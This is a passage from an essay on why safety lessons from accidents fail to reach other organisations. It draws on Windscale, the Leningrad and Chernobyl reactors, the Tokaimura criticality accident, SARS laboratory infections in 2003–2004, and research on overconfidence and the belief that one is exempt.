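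The British secrecy that came afterwards is better documented. According to Wikipedia's *Windscale fire*, the government heavily censored reports on the fire because the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, feared the fire would harm nuclear relations with the United States. The full report of the official inquiry came out in 1988. The government had already covered up a leak of radioactive strontium at the site earlier in the year of the fire. Macmillan wanted Congress to relax the law further, which it did in 1958. A country that hopes to be trusted with another's secrets has a reason to hide its own accidents, so one country's secrecy can encourage another's.

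Enough was known about the Windscale fire for others to learn from it. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) credits the fire with helping to inspire later studies of reactor risk, including an American study which found that much of the danger came from small faults and human error rather than the large failures designers had planned for.

### Leningrad 1975 and Chernobyl 1986

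Secrecy can stop a lesson from passing between two ministries of the same government as effectively as between two countries. The Soviet Union's first large RBMK reactor, a graphite reactor cooled by boiling water, started up near Leningrad in 1973. It belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose deliberately vague name concealed the nuclear weapons programme. Chernobyl, which was getting reactors of the same type, belonged to the Ministry of Power.

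*The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the events of the night of 30 November 1975. Operators were taking one of the two turbines out of service for repair, and an engineer disconnected the wrong generator, the one still running at full power. The reactor shut down automatically. After a shutdown, xenon builds up in an RBMK reactor such as Leningrad's. This gas absorbs neutrons and can make it practically impossible to reach full power again for a day or two. The rules required the operators to wait, but the plant's managers put the electricity plan first, and the deputy head of the shift ordered a quick restart.

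To overcome the xenon, the operators withdrew almost all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction. Only a small region of the core, around fuel channel 13-33, restarted, and it produced all the power. The fuel overheated and the channel burst. A moisture alarm went off, and the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Staff later removed nearly a hundred damaged fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies, and nobody warned the people living nearby.

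Vitaly Borets, an engineer from Chernobyl, was training at the Leningrad plant when the accident happened. He went to the control room the next day to read the shift log, but the plant's director had forbidden staff to share such information with people from the Ministry of Power. The ministry's representatives, who were preparing to run the same type of reactor at Chernobyl and Kursk, could not join the investigation or read its papers. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. One day after the accident, the government approved the design for Chernobyl's third and fourth units.

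Yusov and colleagues rely mostly on memoirs, some by shift members who blame one another, and the investigating commission's findings are still unpublished. The central point has firmer support in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, which concludes that Chernobyl's operating staff "were not aware of the nature and causes" of the Leningrad accident.

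Some of the remedies did reach Chernobyl. In 1976 the designers decided to use slightly richer fuel and to add automatic controls for separate regions of the core. The operating rules also required at least 15 control rods, or their equivalent, to remain in the core, a higher minimum than before. One historian cited by Yusov and colleagues calls these changes a serious modernisation, while the IAEA's advisers call them very limited at most.

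The operators were given the minimum as a rule, but nobody told them that it kept the emergency shutdown from speeding up the reaction. During a test on 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's Unit 4 let the margin fall below 15 rods' worth in a reactor that was again full of xenon. The control desk had no gauge for the margin, and a computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. Nearly all the rods were fully raised, and each had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. When the rods were lowered from that position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there briefly sped up. Soviet specialists calculated after the accident that with only seven rods' worth of margin, the emergency system would have increased the reaction for the first eight seconds.

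An honest account of the Leningrad accident would have warned Chernobyl's operators about restarting a xenon-filled reactor with few rods in the core, though perhaps not about the rods themselves. Vitaly Abakumov, an engineer on the Leningrad shift, argues that the rod effect could not have caused an explosion in that reactor as it did at Chernobyl.

The warning about the rods came from Ignalina in Lithuania, where staff discovered the effect in 1983. This time the chief engineering organisation wrote to every plant with an RBMK and said that it intended to restrict the full withdrawal of rods. It never imposed the restriction, and the IAEA's advisers wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The Soviet Union had also not acted on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which were public worldwide. More openness in 1975 would have made the Chernobyl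 accident less likely, but Soviet plants also lost lessons that they had been sent. No strong outside body could insist on changes, because until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry that built the reactors.

Foreign experts then received a misleading account of Chernobyl. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet specialists blamed the accident on an improbable series of violations by the operators and did not mention the fault in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and published it. Six years later, after receiving two Soviet reports, they shifted much of the blame to the design. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. The ban on running the reactor for long periods below 700 megawatts, for example, did not exist until after the accident. As with the contaminated meat at Sverdlovsk, readers had been given a cause,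 which in this case drew their attention from the reactor to the operators.

### Could safety facts have been separated from weapons facts?

Nuclear secrecy had a serious purpose, since a state takes longer to build a bomb when it has to work out more for itself. According to an account in the US State Department's files, the Americans had to reconsider their relationship with Britain after the war partly because Britain had decided to start its own production, for which it would need raw materials and industrial know-how. That know-how includes safety knowledge, because a plant that avoids fires and fatal accidents produces more plutonium. The fire at Windscale permanently ended production in Pile 1. Secrecy may have delayed other states, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949 or Britain from doing so in 1952.

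This argument is weakest for criticality. The main lesson was to use narrow vessels, and McLaughlin and colleagues say that managers adopted them despite "their cost and production drawbacks". A rival who took the advice would, if anything, have produced less at first. The quantities that cause accidents also reveal little about a weapon. Plutonium dissolved in water can react at well under a kilogram, as it did at Mayak in 1953, whereas the one plant accident with solid metal, in Siberia in 1978, involved about ten kilograms. The 1946 law allowed the US Atomic Energy Commission to release any data it judged harmless to national security. The first *Nuclear Safety Guide* came out at the height of the arms race, which shows that safety data could be separated from weapons secrets in practice.

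The secrecy about graphite is harder to judge. Advice on annealing a plutonium pile helps keep it in production, so an American official who wanted to slow the British programme could reasonably have withheld it. By the mid-1950s, however, US officials had begun to think that slowing down an ally that already had the bomb was not worthwhile.

There was almost no military reason to keep the Leningrad accident secret. The ministry withheld the details from Soviet engineers who were about to run the same type of civilian reactor and already had its drawings. The secrecy protected the ministry's reputation and construction plan, and it persisted because the ministry, which also made nuclear weapons, treated all its accidents as secret.

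However, even a carefully edited report can reveal secrets. American intelligence would have learned from an account of the accident involving vessel 18, with its date and location, that Mayak existed, that it was processing plutonium and roughly how strong its solutions were. Oak Ridge needed to know only that operators somewhere had poured solution into a wide vessel wrongly logged as empty, that the liquid had foamed and heated up, and that the operators had not realised it was a chain reaction.

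## Why newcomers think an accident elsewhere does not apply to them

A lesson that gets past secrecy can still fail at the third step, when readers decide whether someone else's accident is relevant to them. Ignoring a report is often sensible, since nobody can act on every one, but people also do it for bad reasons. Cook and Woods named one such habit in the title of their paper, *Distancing Through Differencing*. People with this habit dismiss another group's accident by dwelling on how that group differs from their own. The paper's example is a chemical fire at a large American factory that made high-technology products.

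### A fire that "couldn't happen here"

The fire started during maintenance on a machine in the factory's clean room. Safety systems detected it, shut off the chemicals feeding it and put it out. Nobody was hurt, but the cost may have exceeded a million dollars. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Dekker and colleagues, 2010) describes the case in detail, and Cook and Woods, who co-wrote the book, visited the plant afterwards as outside consultants. The company had an excellent safety record for its industry and detailed written procedures, and most jobs on the machine required two workers, so that one could watch the other.

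When investigators searched the company's files, they found that one of its plants abroad had had a very similar fire earlier the same year. The official report had been slow and incomplete, but the relevant staff at the American plant had heard about the fire informally as soon as it happened. They reviewed it and noted that the other plant was in another country, used a slightly different model of the machine, and had different systems for containing fires. The safety staff decided that such a fire "couldn't happen here" and did not check their own plant for similar hazards. The operators also knew about the fire, and they took it as a sign that workers at the other plant were less skilled, less motivated and less careful.

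Even within the American plant that had the fire, workers on another shift attributed it to the lower skills of the shift involved, and other departments thought it had little to do with them. Woods and colleagues found no evidence that the shifts differed, and one of the workers involved was among the more skilled.

A proper inspection of the plant after the foreign fire could have found several faults. Strict rules covered the tanks, pipes and valves that delivered the flammable chemical but did not apply inside the machine, so workers could begin maintenance while it still contained the chemical. The pipes were labeled outside the machine but not inside, where people worked on them. The two-person rule also failed during critical parts of the job, because in some steps one worker had to read instructions aloud from a screen, and in others the two stood on opposite sides of the machine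 and could not see each other's work. One recommendation after the second fire was to circulate reports faster, which would not have helped people who already knew about the first.

Better safety had also made the staff less wary. Fires with this chemical had once been fairly common, but almost everyone who remembered them had moved into management. Many of the operators had never seen one, so they were newcomers to this danger even though the company was experienced.

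The staff in this case knew about the first fire and gave reasons for dismissing it, so they clearly believed it did not apply to them. But this is a single case, told by consultants, one of whom had warned the plant about this kind of problem a few weeks earlier. The consultants also do not say how many other reports the safety staff had dismissed without harm, and staff who were right to dismiss a hundred reports and wrong to dismiss one would look just as foolish afterwards.

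### When a difference is a good reason

Woods and colleagues advise organisations not to discard an event because it looks different on the surface, since every event is unique at one level and part of a pattern at another. That is true, but it doesn't tell a safety manager what to do with a particular report. A more practical test is to write the accident as a chain of steps, without the names of places and products, and ask whether the difference would have prevented any of them. The manager has good reason to set the lesson aside only if it would have, and if somebody checks that the protection exists and still works.

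The safety staff's reasons for dismissing the foreign fire do badly on this test. The country makes no difference to any step. The model of machine would matter only if the American version kept the chemical out during maintenance, which it did not. Containment systems work after a fire has started, so they are a reason to expect less damage but not fewer fires. The operators' belief in their own skill is harder to check, but the workers abroad would probably have said the same about themselves the day before their fire, so the belief does little to distinguish the two plants.

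Some differences do make a lesson inapplicable. According to *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body, criticality accidents in fuel preparation have all happened in wet processes, when people put too much uranium solution into one tank. Most fuel preparation plants use dry processes, and their managers can reasonably set aside the lesson about wide tanks of liquid if they have made sure water cannot get in.

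The differences that newcomers cite often account for only part of an accident. After Chernobyl, American nuclear executives and regulators argued that it could not happen in the United States. *The Exception or the Rule* (Doroshaw 1986), a hostile magazine article, lists their reasons as differences in reactor design, in safety requirements and in the value that the two governments placed on human life. The design point was sound, because ordinary American power reactors did not have control rods that could briefly speed up the reaction. The point about the value of life does not rule out any of the steps that led to the accident. None of the three reasons addresses the fact that Chernobyl's operators had a safety rule but did not know its purpose, which could happen at a reactor of any design.

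### Optimism about one's own risk

Psychologists have found a similar tendency in people's judgements about their own lives. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Neil Weinstein (1980) asked 258 American college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were about 15 per cent more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and about 20 per cent less likely to experience the bad ones. Some of them must have been wrong, because a group's average risk cannot be lower than its own average, but the survey could not show which ones.

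The students were more optimistic about misfortunes they thought people could control and those for which they had a clear picture of the typical victim. The American operators had such a picture of the foreign workers.

In a second experiment, Weinstein asked students to list the factors affecting their own chances of eight events, then gave such lists to other students to read. The readers were still optimistic about the same events, but less so. People seem to think about their own precautions and forget that others take precautions too. If this holds for organisations, an accident report that described what the other site had been doing right, as well as what went wrong, would be harder to dismiss.

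Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011), in a "cautionary note" on this research, showed that unbiased people could produce the same results. Suppose five people in a hundred will get a disease and everyone knows who they are. Ninety-five people correctly say that their risk is below average, and five correctly say that theirs is twenty times the average. The answers average to the true risk only if the questionnaire allows an answer as high as "twenty times" and the sample includes enough people who will get the disease. Otherwise the group appears too optimistic. This could explain some of Weinstein's results, because many of his bad events were rare. It explains the second experiment less easily, because reading other people's lists does not change the scale or the sample.

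The criticism applies to dangerous technologies because their serious accidents are also rare. Three sites had 14 of the 22 criticality accidents in processing plants, so most other sites may have been right to think themselves safer than average. A student's guess about divorce or heart disease is also very different from a safety committee's decision about a report. The research makes it plausible that newcomers underestimate their own risk, but it does not measure by how much.

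### Who decides to start

Newcomers are also unusual as a group because they chose to take up the work. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied this kind of choice in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), using a game played for money. In each round, players decided privately whether to enter a market that had room for a fixed number of successful entrants, between two and eight. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and each of the rest lost $10. If the market had room for four and nine players entered, their combined profit would be zero, because the four winners would gain $50 in total and the five losers would lose $50.

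Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, while in others it depended on a test of skill, such as a trivia quiz, that the players would take later. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill, so they earned less as a group. They forecast the number of entrants fairly accurately, but many seem to have expected the others to lose.

The effect was stronger when the recruiting notice said that people who were good at trivia could earn more. These volunteers had good reason to think they were better at trivia than most people, but they overlooked that the other players had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. Founders of a laboratory or a company may make the same mistake if they compare themselves with the general public instead of other founders, some of whom have already had accidents.

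In a later study, *Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (2007), Don Moore and Daylian Cain found that too many people entered when the test was easy and too few when it was hard. Players thought about how well they would do themselves and gave too little weight to how easy or hard the test would be for everyone else. Overconfident entry is therefore most likely in work that looks easy from outside. Dissolving a powder in a bucket might look easy, but few people would think that of work in a laboratory where everyone wears a sealed suit. Players who misjudged the game lost only a few dollars of their own, while an accident can kill people who had no say in the decision.

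Entrants can be too optimistic even if nobody is biased. Suppose that ten groups are thinking of starting the same dangerous work, which carries a 10 per cent risk of a serious accident for each group. They estimate the risk at 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 per cent, so the average estimate is right. But if groups start only when their own estimate is below 5 per cent, only those at 2 and 4 per cent will start, and the average estimate among the entrants will be 3 per cent. By their own estimates, the chance that at least one of them will have an accident is about 6 per cent, but the real chance is 19 per cent.

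The two groups could correct the error by asking the other eight for their estimates. If all ten had shared their estimates and used the average, none would have started. But the groups that stay out have little reason to publish theirs, so a newcomer mostly hears from people who also decided the risk was low.

The example assumes that the groups are equally safe and differ only in their estimates. If the group at 2 per cent really is more skilled, it may be right to go ahead. But if only half of each estimate's distance from 10 per cent reflects a real difference in safety, the entrants' true risks are 6 and 7 per cent, on average still more than twice what they estimated.

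### What a clean record is worth

After a few years without an accident, an organisation can cite its own record as a new reason to think it is exempt. Weinstein (1987), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems*, surveyed 296 people in New Jersey and found that they often judged their future risk by their past experience, tending to think that if a health problem had not yet appeared, it never would.

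This reasoning goes badly wrong when accidents are rare. Suppose that 100 laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident every year. Together they can expect about ten accidents in a decade. But each laboratory has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of ten) of getting through that decade without one, so at the end of it about 90 laboratories can truthfully say that they have never had a serious accident.

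A laboratory can also learn very little about its own safety from a decade without an accident. A laboratory with a tenth of the risk would have a 99 per cent chance of a clean decade, so the two would usually have identical records. A laboratory relying only on its own record would need about 300 years without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that its yearly risk was below 1 per cent. The field accumulates 1,000 laboratory-years of experience in a decade, so accidents elsewhere are much better evidence, provided the laboratories report them and are reasonably alike.

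### Tokaimura, September 1999

JCO, a subsidiary of the Sumitomo mining group, had worked with uranium for years before it had Japan's first criticality accident at its nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura. Most of the site handled uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, for commercial power reactors. One small building, used only occasionally, had a licence for uranium enriched to up to 20 per cent. In September 1999, three workers there were preparing a solution of uranium enriched to 18.8 per cent for Joyo, an experimental reactor, when the accident happened. It was the first fuel for Joyo in three years, and JCO had not set up proper training for the job. The World Nuclear Association says the men had often used the same method with uranium below 5 per cent. They did not understand how much difference the higher enrichment made.

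Under the approved procedure, workers dissolved uranium powder in nitric acid in a special vessel, in batches of at most 2.4 kilograms of uranium. They moved the solution into tall, narrow storage columns, where a chain reaction could not start, and filled the product bottles from there. JCO had changed the first step about three years earlier without asking the regulator. Its written procedure called for dissolving the powder in ten-litre steel buckets, which saved about an hour.

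The workers then made a more dangerous change by leaving out the columns. Their tap was only about 10 centimetres above the floor, which made the bottles awkward to fill. A nearby precipitation tank was easier to empty and had a stirrer to mix the solution evenly. But it was 45 centimetres wide and held about 100 litres. McLaughlin and colleagues report that one man stood on some stairs and poured the solution from a five-litre flask while another held a funnel in the tank.

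The men poured four batches into the wide tank on 29 September and two more the next morning. Each batch was within the limit, but the limit did not protect the men once the batches were combined there. At about 10:35 they had almost finished pouring the seventh when radiation alarms went off. By then the tank held about 45 litres of solution containing 16.6 kilograms of uranium. The same amount in the columns would have been well short of a chain reaction.

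The man holding the funnel at the tank received an estimated dose of 16 to 20 gray-equivalents and died 82 days later. The man pouring received an estimated 6 to 10 and died after 210 days. A dose of about 8 to 10 is fatal whatever the treatment. One gray is 100 rad, the unit used for the Mayak doses. The third worker, at a desk a few metres away, received between 1 and 4.5 gray-equivalents and left hospital after almost three months.

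The reaction continued for nearly 20 hours. Water in a cooling jacket around the tank was reflecting neutrons back into the solution, so teams of three took turns opening the pipes outside the building to drain the jacket. Some water stayed inside until they forced it out with argon gas. They then added boric acid, which absorbs neutrons, to keep the reaction from restarting. About five hours after the accident, people living within 350 metres began to leave their homes. None of them received more than 25 millisieverts, half the yearly limit for radiation workers, but this was the first accident at a processing plant to expose the public to a measurable dose.

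JCO's licence, agreed with the government, ruled out the possibility of a criticality accident, and the company had not prepared for one. Its radiation alarms were not part of a criticality alarm system. The workers first gathered at an assembly point where the radiation was far above normal, and JCO had to bring in experts and neutron detectors from other nuclear sites. Government inspectors had visited twice a year, but never while the plant was running.

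The closest precedent was the 1964 accident at Wood River Junction, where a worker also poured solution by hand into a wide tank. The two tanks were almost the same size, and the American one contained about 41 litres of solution at the time. Stratton's account of the accident was in print about twenty years before the Japanese plant opened.

McLaughlin and colleagues list ignorance and a belief in exemption among the likely causes, along with pressure from the company to work more efficiently. The three workers seem not to have known the danger. The evidence of a belief in exemption comes from the licence and concerns the company and the regulator. It does not show whether either had read about Wood River Junction. But they had approved batch limits and narrow columns, which make sense only as precautions against a chain reaction, so somebody had understood the hazard.

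The licensing officials may have thought that these precautions made an accident impossible. The columns were a sound reason to set the Wood River Junction accident aside, because they would have broken the chain of events that led to it. But they no longer protected anyone once the workers began to bypass them. Because the officials did not consider an accident credible, they reviewed the procedures and equipment layout less thoroughly than they should have, and nobody with authority noticed what the workers were doing.

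### What Soviet officials made of Three Mile Island

Unlike the Leningrad accident, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was never a secret. In *The Soviet Syndrome*, Motyl and Karatnycky describe documents about nuclear power that dissidents were circulating in the Soviet bloc as the first stirrings of a debate. Direct comments by Soviet officials on the American accident before 1986 are scarce. Officials more often praised the safety of their own plants without mentioning Three Mile Island.

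The closest thing to a technical argument came from Semenov, a Soviet engineer who headed the IAEA's nuclear energy and safety department and was giving his personal view. In *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union* (1983), he explained that an RBMK reactor had more than 1,000 separate cooling circuits and concluded that "a serious loss-of-coolant accident is practically impossible". The reactor at Three Mile Island had lost much of its cooling water. The difference in design was real, since a burst in one channel of an RBMK need not drain the others. But it was relevant only to loss-of-coolant accidents, and the Chernobyl accident began with a surge in power. Semenov's argument also did not address the broader lesson of Three Mile Island, which applies to any reactor. Woods and colleagues describe that lesson as the danger of small faults combining with operators' misreading of the situation.

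Other claims were less careful. Marples (1986), in *Chernobyl and Nuclear Power in the USSR*, quotes a Radio Moscow presenter who told a British listener in April 1985 that no Soviet nuclear power station had had a major accident that harmed anyone's health. In February 1986 a Radio Kiev broadcaster went further, saying there had not been a single incident in 25 years.

The same month, Rylskii (1986) interviewed Ukraine's minister of power, Vitalii Skliarov, for *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat*. Skliarov put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years" but did not say whether he meant one reactor or all of them. If he meant one reactor, the 26 main units that Semenov listed for the end of 1982 would together have a meltdown about every 385 years on average. Chernobyl's chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, told Rylskii that even if "the incredible" happened, the automatic systems would shut the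 reactor down in seconds, but in the accident two months later the emergency shutdown made the reaction worse.

These statements are weak evidence of what officials believed. Rylskii's article appeared in a magazine that the Soviet embassy published for Americans, and the Moscow presenter was answering a foreigner. At least one official had privately given a very different view. Samoylov (1983), a KGB lieutenant colonel in Moscow, wrote in a memorandum that it was practically impossible to add a protective shell to an RBMK, and that this made the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants the most dangerous.

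Viktor Sidorenko, a nuclear scientist who led work on the causes of the Chernobyl accident, later judged that operators and most designers had thought such an accident impossible. His judgement, quoted in *Soviet Chernobyl vs American Three Mile Island* (Yusov, 2025), is better evidence that they believed themselves exempt. Sidorenko was writing with hindsight, and about colleagues, but his account fits how slowly the staff grasped what had happened.

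This belief came partly from ignorance. Yusov finds that the Soviet press and specialist journals had covered nuclear power fairly openly since the early 1970s, but that usually only officials and staff at the affected plant knew about Soviet accidents. A Soviet engineer was therefore probably more likely to hear about an accident in Pennsylvania than about one near Leningrad. An engineer with only that evidence could reasonably conclude that nuclear accidents happened only abroad, but an official who knew about both accidents could not.

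On 29 April 1986, three days after the Chernobyl explosion, a Radio Moscow commentator blamed the American accident at Three Mile Island on the "criminal neglect" of the plant's owners. In the same weeks, American officials told the public that the Soviet government placed less value on human life. Each side attributed the other's accident to the other's political system, which left its own engineers little to check.

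The United States and the Soviet Union both later changed their nuclear safety practices, but mainly after accidents of their own. Fred Bernthal of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission led a safety delegation to the Soviet Union after Chernobyl. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety*, he found Soviet experts starting new studies of accident probabilities, centralising responsibility for safety and planning faster control rods. He compared this to American regulators' experience after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

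## Starting dangerous work without the skill or supervision it needs

A newcomer who accepts that an accident similar to one elsewhere could happen to them still has to change how they work. This fourth step, putting the lesson into practice, takes money, time and skill, and the skill is hard to learn from accident reports.

### Skill that is hard to write down

In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. The design had been published, and the physicists were good at related work. Yet Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no laboratory got the laser working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from a go-between who had never built the laser was not enough, and some physicists failed even with an experienced builder's help.

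Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by working beside someone who has it. It is hard to write down partly because experts don't always know what they are doing right. For example, one laser design needed a certain wire to be short. Some early builders did not realise this, so they could not have told anyone, but people who copied the layout of a working laser got the short wire anyway.

Newcomers also need some knowledge before they can use what others tell them. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this absorptive capacity in a 1990 paper of that name. They argued that companies do research partly so that they can understand other people's, and that a company which neglects a field may later be unable to recognise useful work in it. Their evidence concerned research spending in American industry, not accidents. The idea also becomes circular if the only sign that an organisation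 lacked this capacity is that it failed to learn. Better evidence is what its staff had done before, who trained them and whether anyone tested them.

Someone who handles uranium solution or a virus without the right skill may get no sign that anything is wrong, whereas someone who builds a laser without the right skill finds that it doesn't work. The dangerous work can go well for weeks without an essential precaution, and the newcomer will probably take that as proof of competence.

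### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a lung disease that spread to many countries in 2003. UN News' *WHO urges precautions in labs after worker in Taiwan, China, gets SARS* puts the toll that August at 8,422 reported cases and 916 deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) had declared the epidemic contained on 5 July. All known infections in the next ten months began in laboratories, except for a few natural cases in southern China that winter.

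The first was in Singapore, at the Environmental Health Institute, which mainly studied diseases that insects carry, such as dengue and West Nile. The institute had agreed to grow live SARS virus during the epidemic because other researchers needed material for test kits, according to the Ministry of the Environment and National Environment Agency's *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003). It began the work on 14 April 2003, in a BSL-3 laboratory that had opened only nine months earlier.

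On 23 August a 27-year-old doctoral student from the National University of Singapore worked there on a frozen sample of West Nile virus. He fell ill three days later. He saw his own doctor, a hospital emergency department and a Chinese physician before the hospital admitted him on 3 September, and tests showed on 8 September that he had SARS. The sample turned out to contain the SARS virus as well as West Nile. Nobody caught SARS from him.

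Singapore's health ministry asked 11 local and foreign experts to investigate and published their report on 23 September. A post on the Chinese-language website Wenxuecity, *病毒、病毒泄漏和阴谋论(二)*, reproduces the text. The panel found that the institute's safety manual had three pages on the BSL-3 laboratory, one of them a floor plan. Staff kept no daily record of who used the laboratory, so the panel could not tell whether anyone handled live SARS virus there on the day of the student's visit, though someone had two days earlier. The laboratory had no gauges to show whether air was flowing inwards, and people could work there alone.

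Nobody had made sure that the student knew how to work in a BSL-3 laboratory. The institute relied on other institutions for formal training, and the panel said his university supervisor had failed to check that he was properly trained and working somewhere safe. The panel attributed this to trust, since so many of Singapore's microbiologists had trained or worked at the same university. The skill the institute lacked was available at two other BSL-3 laboratories in the city. The panel found that staff at the general hospital understood safe practice well and that the defence laboratory had no significant problems.

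The panel wanted trainees to show that they could do the work and to spend "a significant period" under direct supervision, according to Relias Media's *SARS nearly escapes from lab via researcher*. This was urgent because Singapore expected to open about 16 more BSL-3 laboratories soon. The day after the panel's report came out, WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003) warned that a laboratory accident could start an outbreak because so many laboratories now held the virus. WHO planned a meeting in October to revise its safety guidelines.

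The next infection was in Taipei, where a 44-year-old scientist at the National Defense University probably caught SARS on 5 December by handling laboratory equipment without protective gear (Taipei Times, 2003). He flew to Singapore two days later with six colleagues. His fever began on 10 December, the day he came home, but he did not enter hospital until the 16th (Hong Kong Department of Health, 2003). Again nobody else fell ill. WHO said that laboratories might now be the greatest source of danger from SARS, and its new guidelines are dated 18 December, the day after Taiwan confirmed the case.

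About seven weeks later, two workers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing had an illness like SARS, which nobody recognised until investigators found antibodies in their blood that summer. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006) report in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* that a graduate student from the same laboratory, who was studying a different respiratory virus, developed a fever on 25 March 2004. While ill she travelled by train between Beijing and her home province of Anhui, and neither her laboratory nor the hospitals she visited suspected SARS.

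The student's mother, who cared for her, caught SARS and died. A hospital nurse who had looked after the student also caught it. The nurse's doctors treated her for ordinary pneumonia and then for tuberculosis, and she infected her parents, her aunt and two patients who shared her room. Another researcher from the laboratory fell ill on 17 April. The authorities recognised the outbreak on 22 April, four weeks after the student's first symptoms, then quickly quarantined 862 people. The outbreak infected 11 people over three generations of transmission: four laboratory workers, two people who caught SARS from the student and five who caught it from the nurse.

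Neither the student nor the researcher who fell ill in April was known to have worked with live virus. Staff elsewhere in the institute had treated SARS virus to make it unable to infect anyone, then passed it to a general laboratory that normally studied diarrhoea viruses. Nobody had tested whether the treatment worked or checked each batch. The general laboratory was using this material when all four workers probably became infected, and viral fragments from the student's mother closely matched the strain in use there.

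The evidence for this explanation is good but circumstantial. Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004) includes a WHO statement calling the untested material the most likely cause. WHO added that it had not received all the details and could not fully exclude other explanations. CIDRAP News' *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* reports that in May WHO had also expressed serious concerns about how and where the institute handled and stored the virus.

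### What each laboratory could have learned from the last

The Singapore report was of limited use to the laboratory in Taipei. Its main findings concerned an untrained visitor, a contaminated sample and missing records, whereas the Taipei case involved a senior scientist who did not wear his protective gear. But the report showed how slowly doctors might recognise SARS in a laboratory worker. The Singapore student was ill for eight days before a hospital admitted him, and the Taipei scientist had a fever for six. A rule requiring immediate tests for anyone from a SARS laboratory who had a fever would have shortened the delay.

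The Beijing institute could have learned more from the Singapore report. In both cities, a student who was not studying SARS caught it in a laboratory that mainly worked on something else. The institute could have concluded that everyone who shared space with SARS material was at risk. It could then have tested the two workers who fell ill in early February, which would have given it about seven weeks' warning before the student became ill. Liang and colleagues do not say whether anyone at the institute had read the report, but they cite both earlier accidents, and by then WHO had twice warned publicly about laboratories.

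The Beijing laboratory could not have learned from either earlier SARS accident that it should test its inactivated virus. The best precedent was almost fifty years old and came from vaccine manufacture. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories of California sold batches of polio vaccine that still contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) attributes 164 cases of severe paralysis and ten deaths to the vaccine. It also describes outbreaks of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a horse disease, from the late 1930s to the early 1970s, which investigators traced to veterinary vaccines with the same fault. A virologist looking for lessons about SARS in 2004 would have had little reason to read about polio vaccine unless he already understood that his safety depended on whether a virus was really dead. That understanding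 is the sort of prior knowledge Cohen and Levinthal had in mind.

The institute had applied part of the lesson. Its staff knew that live virus was dangerous and treated it in a BSL-3 laboratory before moving it, but they did not check that the treatment had killed it. Liang and colleagues blame the use of people who were accustomed to diarrhoea viruses and unfamiliar with SARS. That seems only partly right, because the need to check that a virus is dead applies to other viruses too. Managers could have caught the mistake without knowing much about the disease if they had asked to see test results before allowing the material out of containment.

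### The experienced scientist

The Taipei accident is evidence against the view that newcomers mainly need training. The health alert *Confirmed SARS case in research laboratory in Taiwan* (2003) describes the patient as a senior scientist who had worked on SARS since June in the island's only laboratory of the highest containment grade. He must have known that he should wear protective gear, so another safety course would probably have made no difference. He was new to SARS, like every other scientist in 2003, but that does not explain why he left the gear off.

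Dhawan and colleagues report that he was hurrying to leave on his trip, that shifts lasted 12 to 14 hours and that the laboratory had no protocol for reporting incidents. His managers could have shortened the shifts, had a colleague watch the riskiest steps and given him someone to report to before he flew. Supervision of this kind helps experienced people as well as beginners, because it doesn't depend on what the person already knows. But a senior scientist can often overrule or avoid whoever is supposed to be watching him.

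Three accidents are too few to show how often inexperience is to blame. In Beijing alone, 13 institutions stored SARS specimens, and most laboratories that held the virus had no known infection. Lack of training was a major factor in Singapore but hardly mattered in Taipei. In Beijing, ignorance, poor supervision or both may explain the missing test.

In September 2004, 75 scientists, safety specialists and others met in Albany, New York, to discuss how to protect people who work with SARS and dangerous strains of influenza. *SARS Coronaviruses and Highly Pathogenic Influenza Viruses* (Taylor, Wentworth and colleagues, 2005) reports that one panel wanted laboratories to validate their inactivation methods thoroughly and worried that some institutions would lack the means to assess risks properly. Participants also generally agreed that a sick worker's supervisor should not be the only person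 to judge the risk. Forty years earlier, a supervisor at a uranium plant in Rhode Island had judged a different kind of risk alone.

### Wood River Junction, 1964

The United Nuclear Corporation, which owned the Wood River Junction plant, already ran a plant at Hematite, Missouri, and based the new plant's procedures on the ones there. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Report of the AEC Technical Review Committee* (1964) describes a manual that covered 44 processes in five volumes, with three sets for the operators. The committee thought the technical side of criticality control was mostly sound. But few of the people on each shift had done the work before.

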